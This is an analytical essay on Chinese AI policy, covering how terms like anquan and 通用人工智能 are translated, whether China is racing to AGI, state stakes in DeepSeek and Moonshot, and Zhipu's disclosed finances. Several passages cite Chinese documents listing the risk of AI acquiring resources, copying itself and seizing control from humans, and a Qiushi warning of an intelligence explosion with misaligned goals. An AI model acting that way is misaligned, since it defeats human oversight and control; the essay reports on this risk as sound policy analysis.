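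A small group also makes it easy to mistake repetition for agreement. If a think tank, a newspaper and a congressional witness all quote Liang from ChinaTalk, they share one translation and any mistakes in it. Attending events in person avoids this problem but can leave readers without a transcript. Graylin and colleagues, for example, reported from the July conference in Shanghai that training the best models still relied largely on advanced Nvidia chips, accessed through partners abroad, and their readers cannot check who said so.

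### What machine translation has changed

Anyone can now get a rough English version of a Chinese article in seconds. This helps most with finding relevant articles, since an analyst who can't read Chinese can go through dozens and pay a translator only for the two that matter. Readers can also check a newsletter's translation against the original, which few could do before.

The quality of the English versions varies a good deal. Wallstreetcn's version refers to the "sudden face-to-face jump screen" of Yao, who had joined by video. It also expands HLE, the name of a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, as "Human-Level Evaluation". The best current language models would avoid many such mistakes, but they can't recover words that a transcript got wrong or left out.

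They can even make such errors harder to notice. Video Highlight's notes call DeepSeek "Dipsig", an obvious error, but they also describe "'Skinny' approaches" that improve returns by making better use of existing resources. That explanation sounds sensible, but Tang had probably said "scaling", which means adding more data and compute, almost the opposite.

Chinese readers have the same problem with English sources. *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙's write-up of an American podcast for Wallstreetcn, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel on a model called "Meetos 5", almost certainly Anthropic's Mythos 5. It describes the model in brackets as being at the level of Claude 4 or Opus. Patel was saying that the new model could do far more than Opus, so with this description he seems to be comparing Opus with itself.

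## Safety or security? Translating anquan and other AI terms

A reader who checks the original can correct "Meetos" or "Dipsig". Problems with translating *anquan* (安全) are harder to notice, because both "safety" and "security" look plausible. In English, people who work on AI mostly use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for stopping attackers. Chinese officials use *anquan* for both, as well as for controlling what people read and protecting the state.

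All four meanings appear in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published it as guidance, with its own English translation.

| Meaning | A risk TC260 lists | How Chinese can make it explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | A model makes a bad decision in a self-driving car | Name the accident (事故) or the loss of control (失控) |
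| Cybersecurity | Someone steals a model or hides a backdoor in it | 网络安全 (cybersecurity), 数据安全 (data security) |
| Controlling content | False information threatens "ideological security" | 内容安全 (content), 意识形态安全 (ideology) |
| National security | AI helps non-experts make weapons | 国家安全 (national security) |

Chinese writers who need to be precise usually put another noun before 安全, as in the last three rows. For example, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, contrasts AI *anquan* with 网络安全 and 数据安全 on the grounds that AI risks are more varied and harder to test for.

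The noun after 安全 can also help show whether it means "safety" or "security". 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio site's report on the latest version of the framework, includes both 安全护栏, the guardrails on a model, and 安全厂商, security vendors. The second phrase comes from an official of a cybersecurity industry alliance, so the vendors are almost certainly cybersecurity firms. Translating it as "AI safety companies" would wrongly suggest that the official was talking about an AI safety industry in China.

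### One sentence from the framework

TC260 released version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later. The first sentence of the principles in version 3.0 contains 安全 three times. The table breaks up the relevant part of that sentence and gives two possible translations, along with the word TC260 used in the matching clause of its English text of version 1.0.

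| Chinese | With "security" | With "safety" | TC260's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 秉持共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观 | Uphold a vision of shared, comprehensive, cooperative and lasting security | The same | Security |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | Give equal weight to development and security | Give equal weight to development and safety | Security |
| 以促进人工智能创新发展为第一要务 | Make AI innovation and development the first priority | The same | Neither |
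| 以有效防范化解人工智能安全风险为出发点和落脚点 | Begin and end with preventing AI security risks | Begin and end with preventing AI safety risks | Safety |

The "security" translation reads like a national security policy. A reader in Washington might expect it to lead to screening of foreign technology and tighter control of information. The "safety" translation sounds more like product regulation, in which companies may innovate as long as they test their models and fix the faults. An analyst collecting Chinese statements on AI safety would probably include the "safety" translation and skip the "security" one, though the Chinese is identical.

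The first clause needs "security" in either version because it is a diplomatic formula. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, 2025) connects its four adjectives to the Global Security Initiative, China's programme for international security. The second clause comes after the same formula in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which is a good reason to keep "security" there too.

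The last clause is harder to translate. It refers to the risks that TC260 then lists, which in version 1.0 range from made-up answers to foreign export restrictions that cut off China's supply of chips. Few English speakers would call these restrictions a safety risk. "Safety and security risks", which TC260 used in one heading of version 1.0, is clumsy but more accurate than either word alone.

Arguing over how to translate *anquan* can also distract from the third clause, which makes innovation the first priority in both versions. It's not obvious how that fits with giving development and *anquan* equal weight, and changing the English word doesn't resolve the question.

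Chinese state media don't agree on the translation either. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) appeared on the government's English website the day after TC260 released its "Safety" framework. China Daily (2024) also wrote of "artificial intelligence security", but its *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (September 2026) used "safety". Someone who followed only the English could mistake this for a change of policy, but only the version number had changed in the Chinese title, 人工智能安全治理框架.

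### Mistaking censorship rules for concern about catastrophe

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the American researcher Scott Singer cited the pledge as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about preventing catastrophic AI risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote separately that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

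China Media Project disagreed, pointing to a national standard for generative AI that ten of the 17 companies had helped to draft. The standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. In CSET's translation, it lists 31 "safety risks" of training data and generated content. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and none is about people losing control of AI.

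The standard also lets a model pass when up to 10% of its sampled answers contain one or more of the 31 risks. That threshold might be workable for offensive or politically unwelcome text, but it would be too lax for catastrophic risks.

Censorship is also only part of the standard. Only eight of its 31 risks come under "socialist core values", and these include terrorism and pornography. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers. Developers must also test for excessive refusals, using at least 500 questions that a model should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. The content of a model's answers may still be restricted. When China Media Project asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the DeepSeek and Zhipu models it tested replied only that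 the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups.

CSET's choice of "safety" makes this misreading easier, though its translators explain the choice openly. The standard's Chinese authors had called it "Basic security requirements" in English. CSET changed the word because it thought they were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. It still used "security" for passages on software vulnerabilities, and it also chose case by case in a translation of a draft AI law. This convention is sensible, but neither word fits a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party, because that involves neither an accident nor an attack. English has no good equivalent for this meaning of *anquan*, and "content control" is probably the clearest option.

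China Media Project concluded that the companies probably understood their pledge in much the same terms as the standard, but this goes beyond the evidence. A company can help write content rules and also worry about dangerous models, so the pledge has to be judged by its own wording.

### Mistaking concern about control for censorship

"AI safety" can mean censorship in China, but TC260's framework is good evidence that it doesn't always. Version 1.0 already listed the risk that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes proposals in version 2.0 for human control at critical stages and "circuit breakers" in extreme situations. Version 1.0 had four governance principles, and version 3.0 has a fifth, which includes preventing loss of control (防范失控).

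TC260 goes further in the preface to version 3.0, writing that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This sentence can't sensibly be read as a call for censorship. It also doesn't contain the word 安全, so searching only for that word would miss it.

Chinese researchers have discussed such risks for years under the term *anquan*. Liu Yuqing and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, considered AI whose autonomous consciousness might be uncontrollable, and how to give it human values. Their English abstract calls these "security risks", so an English speaker searching for Chinese work on AI safety could easily miss the paper. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, uses *anquan* for preventing an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster, and recommends planning for worst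 cases and building in spare capacity for failures. He is a doctoral student at the Central Party School who works on national security policy, so a reader might have expected him to use the term quite differently.

"Control" also needs care. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage in version 2.0 on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The passage is about dangerous knowledge reaching terrorists, not an AI escaping human control. The adjective 可控 (controllable) is also ambiguous. In 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, it appears in 安全可控, which describes AI that is safe or secure and that people can control. In the similar phrase 自主可控, it normally describes technology that China can control without depending on foreign suppliers.

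Chinese officials can worry about both censorship and loss of control, but they haven't given the two concerns the same legal force. Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. TC260's framework, which covers loss of control, is only guidance. They also concluded that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience. Part of their evidence is that TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of at the UN meetings the following week. This makes it less likely that the passages on loss of control were written to impress foreigners, but it doesn't show how much money or staff time the concern receives.

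### 通用人工智能 and AGI

A similar choice of translation affects claims about what China is trying to build. The term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The second sounds much more ordinary, and European law already uses it for the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

CSET's translators chose "general purpose AI" in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an article based on an interview with Zhu, a leading AI scientist at Peking University. They explained that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That may be true of most writers, but it doesn't describe Zhu well. He told Yuan that such a system must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions from its own values. He has designed a test for it that draws on developmental tests for human infants. An English reader who sees "general purpose AI"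 in the title could easily think that Zhu wants a more versatile chatbot.

CSET's English title also begins with "The Race to", which is not in the Chinese. Yuan's headline calls 通用人工智能 "not only a technological competition" (不仅是科技竞争), but also a struggle over who controls the narrative. The translators may just have wanted a smoother title. But an analyst searching English translations for Chinese references to an AI "race" would find this title, even though the translators added the word.

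Other Chinese authors use the term for something closer to AGI. In a draft report, Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and Alibaba described a leap from weak AI to strong AI (强人工智能), and gave 通用人工智能 in brackets as another name for strong AI. Liu Yuqing and colleagues put "AGI" after 强人工智能. Founders often say "AGI" in English when speaking Chinese, which leaves the translator nothing to choose but doesn't show what the speaker means by it.

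So counting how often 通用人工智能 appears in government plans can't show whether China is pursuing AGI, because a city that promises to support it may have hospital chatbots in mind. Always translating the term as "general-purpose AI" would be just as misleading, since that would hide the ambition of people like Zhu. A claim about Chinese goals should rest on how the document defines the term or, if it gives no definition, on what the document would fund or require.

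### English names change too

The English terms are changing too, so they can't serve as a fixed standard for judging the Chinese ones. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the US turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whose full name contains neither word. China's counterpart, by contrast, has "safety" in its English name. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it the China AI Safety and Development Association, while Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a "Network".

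An institute's name is an unreliable guide to its work. Going by names, China took up AI safety just as Britain and America gave it up, but the British institute still tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its change of name also nearly disappears in Chinese, where 人工智能安全研究所 naturally translates both the old name and the new one.

### Checking a translation without reading Chinese

Someone who doesn't read Chinese can still catch many of these problems, most usefully by asking for the original term whenever an argument depends on a single word. If a newsletter reports that an official called for "AI safety", its author should be able to supply the Chinese characters, and the reader can compare the ones next to 安全 with the compounds in the first table. A separate search for 失控 is also worthwhile.

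Chinese authors' own choice of English word is weak evidence of what they mean. In one engineering journal, Jia Kun and colleagues (2026) translated 安全治理 as "Security Governance". Two of the same authors also worked on *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which translates 安全风险 as "Safety Risk".

The issuing body is often a better guide to what *anquan* means than the English title. TC260 sets cybersecurity standards and works under the internet regulator, which also polices online content, so its use of *anquan* probably covers both hacking and political content. A foreign ministry text is more likely to repeat diplomatic formulas. Weng's article shows that a student at a party institution can publish on AI disasters, but it doesn't commit the party to anything. Checking whether a document is binding also helps.

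Comparing a term's uses within a document is easiest when an official translation exists. The contents pages of version 3.0 are in both languages with the same numbering, so a reader can match the headings. Sections 2.3 and 3.3 both use 衍生安全风险 in Chinese, but the English has "Secondary safety risks" in the first and "derivative safety risks" in the second, which look like two categories.

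## Is China racing to AGI? Projected motives and assumed state control

A good translation shows what a Chinese official wrote about AGI, but readers still have to infer what the official wants. Many Americans believe China is racing the US to AGI, and *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) describes that belief as a key reason for US controls on chip exports. Others think only American companies are racing. Neither side has much direct evidence of what Chinese leaders think, so people are tempted to guess at the leaders' motives or assume that the labs simply do what the state wants.

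### Mirror-imaging

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for CIA analysts, describes mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming the other side will act as the US would. In 1977, American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they could think of no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful to South Africa. In 1998, the agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests. They had assumed the threat of American sanctions would deter the new government.

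In both cases mirror-imaging made analysts too relaxed. In the AGI debate, people usually warn that it makes analysts too alarmed. Chan argues that Washington projects its own attitudes onto Beijing, assuming that if the US is racing, China must be too. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes how this happens in meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Chinese officials say little about AGI in public, so Americans speculate, sometimes about a hidden "Manhattan Project".

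Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who thinks AGI is hype may assume that Chinese leaders are too sensible to chase it. Even Chan's careful tests for a race have this problem. If Beijing were sprinting to AGI, he would expect it to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, centralise computing power and favour closed models. But these tests partly describe how an American would race. They are better at detecting a sprint than a long race, in which a Chinese leader might limit Nvidia imports to protect Huawei's sales, and support open models because foreign developers help to improve them.

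Heuer advised analysts to judge another country by how it sees its own interests. Where they can't find that out, they may have to fall back on mirror-imaging, which means assuming the other country thinks as they do, but they shouldn't put much confidence in the result.

### The case that China is racing

Leaders of several Chinese AI labs have spoken openly about pursuing AGI. Liang has named it as DeepSeek's goal for years, and Moonshot's Yang said he chose his company's name because reaching AGI was a "moonshot". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is, not simply to make money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a presentation in autumn 2025. He called AGI a certainty and only a starting point for superintelligence, which would surpass people and repeatedly improve itself. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so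 a forecast of ever more powerful AI also suits its business.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November 2026 lab leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's Yao Shunyu called the concept "a very plain idea".

Tencent had reorganised around large models over the previous year. It hired Yao from OpenAI in December 2025 and created new units for AI infrastructure and data. In March 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Tencent was dissolving its AI Lab, founded in 2016, and moving some staff to Yao's Hunyuan model team. CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat* puts Tencent's AI spending at about 18 billion yuan in 2025 and reports that the company planned to at least double it in 2026. Tencent's capital spending reached 31.9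 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it on computing power and model work. That was equal to 40% of its capital spending for all of 2025.

It is less clear that Tencent has turned towards AGI. CIW describes a strategy of building AI into WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. A January profile in Caixin Global presents Yao as an advocate of practical AI for users. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), a translated conversation between Yao and another Tencent executive, also emphasizes practical uses, though they were speaking at a conference on industry applications. Chip purchases are weak evidence either way, because a company would buy many of the same chips to pursue AGI or to improve a WeChat assistant.

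The government also treats AI as a contest. Its five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous one. Martin Chorzempa, who gave these counts in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), also pointed to military phrases in the plan, such as "storm heavily fortified positions". State funds have been buying stakes in the labs. Cheng (2026), in the state-run *China Daily* article *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, called this a "strategic national move" towards self-sufficiency.

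In mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. At least some people in the party therefore probably take such ideas seriously.

### The case that it is not

A country can compete hard in AI without aiming for AGI, and China's official plans mostly concern applications. The 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing. The "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, doesn't refer to it directly. The new five-year plan encourages only exploring paths towards 通用人工智能 (AGI or general-purpose AI), and the government's annual work report for 2026 leaves the term out. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, concluded that officials consider AGI worth researching but not urgent.

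The term is ambiguous, but that matters less here than how little attention it gets. Chan cites a 2023 *People's Daily* article as evidence that officials use it to mean only general-purpose AI. But the passage he quotes also describes it as "strong AI" that can generalise as people do, which fits AGI at least as well.

Racing also requires a belief that it matters who reaches AGI first. Chan found little sign of this belief in Chinese discussions. At the January summit in Beijing, Yao argued that Chinese teams could quickly copy and improve on a method once someone had shown that it worked. Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in the US before China caught up in consumer apps. A government that shared this view would have much less reason to hurry than one that expected whichever country reached AGI first to dominate the rest.

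The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the idea of a race "powerful, yet misleading". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy are driving Chinese developers to compete in other ways. The constraints make motives harder to judge, because a lab with too few chips would concentrate on efficiency and applications whether or not it wanted AGI.

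Cautious official language is weak evidence against a secret AGI project, since a government running one would also say little. Chan replies that a government hiding such a project would probably also stop founders from talking about AGI, and that several state institutes have AGI in their names. This makes a cover-up less likely, though a secret project could exist alongside public ones.

Diplomatic language can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that Xi expects machines far more capable than people. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported in September that he and Xi had agreed to discuss its risks and benefits. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches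 importance" to the new term, a polite response that doesn't predict how capable AI will become.

The *Qiushi* article is harder to dismiss. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called its language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet. However, jacquesthibs noted that it may express only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down. The article alone also can't show whether leaders who feared an intelligence explosion would race to control it, negotiate with the US or tighten their rules at home.

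### Who is "China"?

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes China as "obsessed with state control and adoption". This may describe many officials, but it hardly fits Liang, who made little effort to keep his own app's users. State media also present the country as a single actor when it suits them. The *Global Times* article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) claimed Moonshot's Kimi K3 for the "China team". It makes more sense to ask about each group separately.

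| Group | What it has said or done about AGI | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Several name it as their goal | What their labs research |
| Large companies | Alibaba's chief executive predicts superintelligence. Tencent is building AI into WeChat | Budgets, chips and products |
| Ministries and planners | They concentrate on applications and seldom mention AGI | Subsidies, government purchasing and rules |
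| Local governments | Some promise to support it, in much the same terms as ordinary AI | Office space, some computing power and local investment |
| Top leaders | A 2023 Politburo statement used the term. Xi didn't mention AGI at a 2025 Politburo session on AI | They can overrule all the others |

There are differences even within these groups. Geopolitechs notes that executives' remarks about AGI are often personal views, because many companies have no shared definition of it. Zhu Song-Chun, whose Beijing institute pursues AGI by a different route, said that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money and attract attention. He has a reason to belittle his competitors, but his remark suggests that founders' speeches don't always describe their research plans.

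Graylin and colleagues reported that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A city that invests in an "AGI" company may therefore mainly want jobs and tax revenue.

### State money in DeepSeek and its rivals

If the state controlled every lab, these differences would matter much less. Reports of state investment in DeepSeek seemed to support the idea of state control. Fortune (2026) wrote in May that DeepSeek had taken its first outside investment and that "the check came from the Chinese government." It named the Big Fund, which finances China's chipmakers, as the lead investor. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* suggested that DeepSeek was becoming a "state-backed national champion", but noted that the round hadn't closed and none of the parties had commented.

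When the round closed in June, the state investor was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, rather than the Big Fund itself, and it supplied less than 2% of the money. Fortune's article had presented reports about an unfinished deal as fact.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the ownership of five Chinese labs in August and found that Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek. According to reports on DeepSeek's funding deal, the state fund, which held 0.28%, was the only outside investor with a vote. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) explained that the commercial investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. The state fund's vote can't defeat Liang's majority, but it may give officials a formal channel into the company.

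The second round raised the state's share of DeepSeek to a little under 5%, but the state's influence depends more on who manages the new investors' partnership than on the exact percentage. If Liang manages it, the state probably gained little influence from its larger investment.

State money in a lab can be hidden from view, as it is at Moonshot. Its Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them government bodies. WireScreen traced the owners behind each shareholder and found 18 government bodies with a combined stake of 18.1%. This kind of calculation multiplies the stakes along a chain of ownership. If a fund owned 10% of a lab and a city had supplied half of the fund's money, the city's share would be 5%.

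The 18.1% shows whose money is invested, but not who makes the decisions. The largest part, 7.4%, belongs to the national pension fund, and smaller parts belong to bodies such as the city government of Yangzhou. Investors in a venture capital fund normally leave decisions to its managers, and these 18 bodies would have to coordinate to act as one. The figure also covers only the Beijing company, not any holding company abroad, in which other investors may own shares.

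By this measure, Moonshot had about 65 times as much state ownership as DeepSeek in August, yet reporters called DeepSeek, not Moonshot, a national champion. They seem to base that label more on a lab's fame than on its state ownership.

The labs' private investors also make central direction look less likely. Tencent has invested in all five of the labs WireScreen studied, and Alibaba in three. Both companies also develop competing models. Founders keep control of at least three of the labs, and none of the five began as a state-owned company.

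### Influence without ownership

The state can influence the labs without owning any shares, mostly by making some choices cheaper than others, so they aren't simply private companies either. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, wrote that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies had also reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because winning large public contracts more or less required it. Sun concluded that the state wasn't telling companies which models to build.

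Some companies also push back. Graylin and colleagues reported that central and local governments both wanted shares in startups, but that firms planning to expand abroad often resisted because state ownership could harm them there. Those firms could not resist if they were merely arms of the state. But in July Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of advanced models, and officials can probably stop a lab from releasing a model much more easily than they can make it invent a better one.

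Party membership is a poor guide to state control. WireScreen counted seven party members on a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, and most of the seven were officials or laboratory directors. But the party can pressure founders who aren't members.

### A forecast of centralisation in 2026

At least one forecast of a state-led race includes dates. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defence of part of its scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. In the scenario, China starts concentrating those chips in a single national effort in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027. The effort ends up with two thirds of the country's compute, or 10% of the world total. The forecasters called this speed a conservative assumption, meaning that it favoured China, so they may have expected a slower process.

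In February 2026, Chan saw no sign that the government was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The next month's five-year plan included a national computing network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explained in DigiChina's forum that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres so that fewer chips sit idle. It doesn't give the chips to one lab, as the predicted project would, though it could make a later takeover easier by showing officials where the spare capacity is.

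Later evidence also suggests that the labs' resources are still divided. In July, Graylin heard that labs were training their best models through partners abroad, whose chips Beijing would find hard to seize. DeepSeek raised its own money for chips in the autumn. Pilz and Khan estimate that ByteDance's Seed, which is part of a private company and not a national project, has the most compute of the Chinese labs.

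With less than a month of 2026 left, there is no public sign that the predicted concentration has begun. The government could have secretly started a small project, but it would struggle to hide one that used two thirds of the country's compute, because cloud customers would lose capacity and listed companies' accounts would probably show the change.

The same scenario put China three to six months behind the US through 2028. That has been fairly accurate so far, since estimates from late 2026 range from about two to seven months. But the forecasters thought China would need to concentrate its compute to stay this close, and its labs have apparently managed it without doing so. This suggests that a lab's compute matters less for the gap than they assumed, or that distillation and other ways of following the leaders matter more.

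### Telling the explanations apart

Heuer compared good analysis to medical diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the possible illnesses and looks for tests that distinguish between them. State investment in AI fits almost every explanation of what China is doing, so, like a fever, it does little to distinguish between them.

| Hypothesis | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
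| Top leaders are directing a race to AGI | The state takes over companies' chips, or moves leading researchers into one secret project | Labs keep buying their own chips and publishing their best models |
| Some companies are racing, while the state promotes AI in general | Founders give up easy revenue for research, and official plans stay focused on applications | Founders cut research when products become more profitable |
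| Applications come first, and AGI is mostly a slogan | Labs spend new money on products and train fewer frontier models | Labs keep paying for research that has no obvious customer |
| Top leaders are keeping their options open | The state builds very large clusters and gains votes in labs, but leaves research to them | Leaders publicly commit to AGI, or ignore clear signs that it is near |

More than one of these hypotheses can be true, because they concern different people. The second fits DeepSeek well, given Liang's spending and his neglect of consumers. The third may fit parts of Tencent. For top leaders, the first has the least support, and the evidence doesn't show whether they are focused on applications or keeping their options open.

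A government order to stop publishing model weights would fit a state-led race to AGI, but Beijing might also issue one in response to American export controls or to gain something to bargain with. A state takeover of private companies' chips would be much stronger evidence of a race, since few other aims would justify it.

Heuer also cited a study of five surprise attacks in which analysts kept trusting their general assumptions despite specific warning signs that contradicted them. Sceptics could repeat this mistake by explaining away each new sign, starting with the *Qiushi* article, because they already believe that Beijing doesn't care about AGI. They can guard against it by deciding in advance which observations would change their minds. People who believe in a race should do the same, and they already need to explain the lack of a national project.

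## What the Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses disclosed

Outsiders can learn who owns a Chinese lab and how it spends its money much more easily once it sells shares to the public. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Each had to publish a prospectus first and now has to report its results regularly. Before these listings, outsiders mostly pieced together the finances of China's AI startups from funding announcements and leaks.

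### What a listing adds

The biggest change is that if a prospectus registered in Hong Kong contains an untrue statement, investors can sue the people responsible and prosecutors can charge them. In a December 2025 notice, Zhipu, which trades as Knowledge Atlas Technology, reminded investors to rely only on the prospectus it would register with Hong Kong's Registrar of Companies. Its directors accepted responsibility for the notice's accuracy.

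A listed company must also publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business. Zhipu warned, as founders seldom do in speeches, that it depends on other companies for computing power and that there are "substantial uncertainties" about whether anyone will achieve AGI.

Some parts of a filing are more reliable than others. The stock exchange takes no responsibility for the contents, and the auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements. Zhipu's claim to be China's second-largest developer of general-purpose models, with 6.6% of the market in 2024, came from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Zhipu's revenue of 312 million yuan was 6.6% of institutions' spending on such models, but 5.9% of the market including individual customers. The company in third place had 6.4%, so a slightly different definition of the market could have changed the order.

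Management's commentary deserves even more caution because it can include claims that no auditor could check. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, for example, includes a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers use.

### Zhipu's accounts

The table gives Zhipu's main figures in millions of yuan. The 2026 figures come from The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

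| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 144 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 788 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 |
| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4,718 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | About 2,100 | About 2,000 |

Zhipu spent more than four times its revenue on research in 2025. But its net loss makes its position look worse than it was, because part of the loss used no cash. About 937 million yuan came from changes in the recorded value of shares that early investors had the right to sell back, and another 558 million was share-based pay. Without these items and the cost of listing, Zhipu lost about 3.2 billion yuan.

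Zhipu's balance sheet can just as easily be mistaken for a sign of insolvency. At the end of 2025, its liabilities exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan, but 10.1 billion yuan of those liabilities were the same investors' shares, which accounting rules treated as debt until they became ordinary shares on the day of the listing.

Zhipu has become less dependent on a few customers. Its five largest customers provided 61.5% of its revenue in 2023 and 40% in the first half of 2025, and no customer provided more than 10% in full-year 2025. Zhipu made about half of its purchases from its five largest suppliers in the first half of 2025, and 13.4% from the largest, so it doesn't seem to rely on a single cloud company for its computing power.

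The US put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what they can buy without a US licence. Zhipu said in its prospectus that this hadn't materially affected its business, because it had not relied on any item covered by US export rules between 2022 and June 2025. That is surprising, because Chinese labs mostly used Nvidia chips to train large models at the time. Zhipu may have rented its computing power from other companies that had bought the chips, so the statement isn't good evidence that it trained its models without Nvidia chips.

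Zhipu's directors also expected no serious harm in the near future, provided the US didn't extend its restrictions. The US extended them in November 2026 by limiting chip rentals. Being put on the Entity List didn't cripple Zhipu, whose revenue more than doubled and research spending rose by 45% in the year after it was added.

### From spending to rented chips

Outsiders can also use the accounts to estimate roughly how many chips Zhipu rents. Capital expenditure would be a badly misleading basis for this estimate. It fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, even though Zhipu paid its computing suppliers more for research that year. The fall came from Zhipu switching from mostly leasing machines, which it recorded as capital expenditure, to mostly buying computing as a service, which it recorded as an ordinary expense.

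Research spending is a better starting point, but it includes staff pay. Zhipu paid all its employees a total of 1,363 million yuan, including share awards. Even if all of that went to researchers, 1,817 million yuan of research spending would be left for computing and everything else.

This gives three rough cases:

- **Low:** all the pay went to researchers, and a fifth of the remainder went on data and other costs. That leaves about 1.45 billion yuan for computing.
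- **Middle:** computing cost 2 billion yuan.
- **High:** only half the pay went to researchers, and the rest of the research budget went on computing. That makes about 2.5 billion yuan.

The hourly price has to come from other sources. DeepSeek assumed $2 per GPU-hour for its H800s, and Denain and Wu used a range of $1.50 to $3. At $2 an hour, renting one chip for a year costs $17,520. At 7 yuan to the dollar, 2 billion yuan is about $286 million, which would rent about 16,000 chips for a year.

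| Price per chip-hour | Low: 1.45 billion yuan | Middle: 2 billion yuan | High: 2.5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 16,000 chips | 22,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| $2 | 12,000 chips | 16,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
| $3 | 8,000 chips | 11,000 chips | 14,000 chips |

Zhipu probably had access to between 8,000 and 27,000 chips for research in 2025, if they were similar to H100s or H800s. If it rented cheaper and weaker chips, it would have had more of them, but not necessarily more computing power. The middle estimate is about 0.6% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country.

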